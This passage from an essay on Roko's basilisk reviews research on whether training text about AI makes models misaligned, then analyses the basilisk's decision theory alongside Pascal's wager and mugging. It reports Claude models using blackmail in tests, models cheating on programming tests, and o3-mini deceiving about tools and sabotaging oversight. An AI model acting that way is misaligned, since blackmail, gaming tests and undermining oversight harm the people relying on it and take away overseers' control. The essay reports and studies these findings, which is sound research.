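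This possibility is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions or values its developers meant it to have, and the worry is that training an AI on descriptions of misaligned AIs can make it misaligned too.

### What texts about AI do to AI

Anthropic has blamed this process for its Claude models' use of blackmail in tests. The company said in 2026 that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the company as saying that its later training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic knows more about Claude's training than anyone else does, but its remarks quoted in the press state its belief about the cause without comparing Claude with a model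 that was never trained on such stories.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the training text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. They had written matching training stories and articles for only some of these scenarios.

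| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices where matching texts existed | Misaligned choices where none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Extra texts about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI can evidently change a model's choices. But the extra stories of misbehaviour made a difference of only six percentage points, and none on questions the stories did not cover. They also made up about 1% of the training text, which must be far more than the basilisk's share of the internet. The stories about good behaviour had a much larger effect.

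Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as assistants. After this, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although adding such stories near the end of the initial training caused a lasting increase in misalignment. They acknowledge that their study was limited by its use of simple two-option questions and models well behind the frontier.

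OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with a larger model and more realistic tests. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, either the good examples or the bad ones. (Midtraining is a stage between initial training on general text and later training on how to behave.) The bad examples made the model choose worse on questions close to the stories, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. When the model acted as an agent, the two versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and OpenAI says it has no good explanation for this.

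Texts can also affect a model indirectly, by changing what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models could then receive identical later training and end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this kind of influence is fragile. Their models assigned ships to trade routes. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced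 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The gap between what a model professes and how it behaves can be worse than that. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests are known to become misaligned in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by giving a model some 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents.

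The side effect comes from practising misconduct, not from reading about it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini showed more deception about tools and more sabotage of human oversight as it learned to cheat during training.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would want revenge on people who had refused to help create it. They do suggest that such a desire would be most likely to come from what developers train a model to do, since even a few training examples can easily outweigh a large amount of reading. Someone who worries about a vengeful AI should therefore probably worry more about how companies reward their models than about an old forum post. However, the experiments are a poor guide to systems far larger than the ones they used.

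Even a strong effect would not support Roko's argument. If his post made a future AI vengeful, the AI would punish people because of how it was trained, not to get their help.

### Small chances of a terrible punishment

Someone can accept that all these stories are improbable and still want to help, just in case. A house probably won't burn down, but people insure it. With the usual payoffs, let *u* be the chance of punishment for a person who refuses and *v* the chance for a person who helps. Refusing has an expected utility of −100*u*, and helping has −2 − 100*v*. Helping is therefore better only if

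*u* − *v* > 0.02.

Helping is worthwhile only if refusing raises the chance of punishment by more than two percentage points compared with helping. The simpler rule, that helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of punishment is above 2%, assumes that helpers are never punished.

For a harm of *H*, the threshold is 2/*H*, so a harm of 1,000,000 makes helping worthwhile if refusing is more dangerous by just over two chances in a million. This is what gives the argument its grip on people who think that the probability is tiny. But a larger harm multiplies the difference between *u* and *v* whichever way the difference goes:

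| Size of the harm | Gain from helping if refusers are in more danger by 1 in 10,000 | Gain from helping if helpers are in more danger by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| 20,000 | 0 | −4 |
| 1,000,000 | +98 | −102 |

Supposing that the torture would be worse cannot show that anyone should help. It makes it more important to know whether refusers or helpers are in more danger, but it does not settle which group is.

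Helpers could be in danger for several reasons. A rival AI might punish people who had assisted its competitor. An AI with a strong sense of responsibility might punish people who rushed to build something dangerous. Ziz LaSota expected to be tortured by unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world. In Roko's scenario, the less generous donors fared far worse than people who had ignored existential risk.

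A defender can reply that these possibilities are less natural than the original one. An AI that is glad to exist seems more likely to be grateful to the people who helped than to hurt them, and the argument needs only a slight difference in probability if the harm is large enough. I don't think this reply is foolish, but gratitude is a reason to reward helpers, and the argument needs a reason to torture everyone else. Nobody has observed an AI of the relevant kind, so it is hard to justify a claim about which possibility is more likely when the difference is one in a million.

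Pascal's wager has the same weakness. If believing in God brings an infinite reward, then believing is worth any finite loss, however small the chance that God exists. But another god might give the infinite reward only to atheists, or to followers of a different religion, and the comparison is then between two infinite quantities. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* made this objection to the basilisk, since one can imagine any number of beings that might resurrect people and punish them for pursuing the wrong goal. The commenter wrote, "There's no particular way to know which god to bet on". *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the resemblance as more than a coincidence, and considers how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments in a community that set its ideal of rationality against religion.

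Roko's punishment could be finite, which makes it closer to *Pascal's mugging*, a problem Yudkowsky named in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest, a return of 2,000 times the money would make the deal worthwhile. Pascal thinks the chance is lower, so the mugger keeps raising the offer and eventually gets the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

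Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. One proposal is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If no harm could count for more than 10,000, helping the AI would be worthwhile only if refusing raised the chance of punishment by more than 0.02 percentage points. Another is to lower the probability of a claim as the stakes it describes go up, so that the mugger gains nothing by raising the stakes. Both proposals have drawbacks. A limit on value means that saving more lives hardly matters beyond some point, and a steep enough penalty on large claims could make someone reject good evidence that they could help a great many people.

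In Pascal's mugging, the mugger tells Pascal what he will do in return for the wallet. However dishonest the mugger looks, his offer presumably makes Pascal a little more likely to get the reward by handing over the wallet than by keeping it. The future AI has not told anyone what it will do, and the people who have made claims on its behalf disagree about whom it will punish.

Even real threats can cancel out. Elga noted that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him and each to be tortured if it *surrendered*. When he received the message, he would then think that he was probably one of those brains and should not surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains that would suffer for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil could then add millions that would suffer for surrendering.

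The same calculation applies to a person who thinks they may be a copy. Suppose *M* copies will suffer if they refuse and *K* copies will suffer if they help, alongside one original who is safe. At the usual payoffs, helping is better if 100(*M* − *K*)/(*M* + *K* + 1) is more than 2. If *M* is 1,000 and *K* is 0, the result is almost 100. If both are 1,000, the result is 0, and the person should keep their money. Elga disliked the idea that such a "brain race" could decide whether the planet survives. Someone worrying about a future AI has to guess both numbers, whereas Dr. Evil could at least count the brains in his own base.
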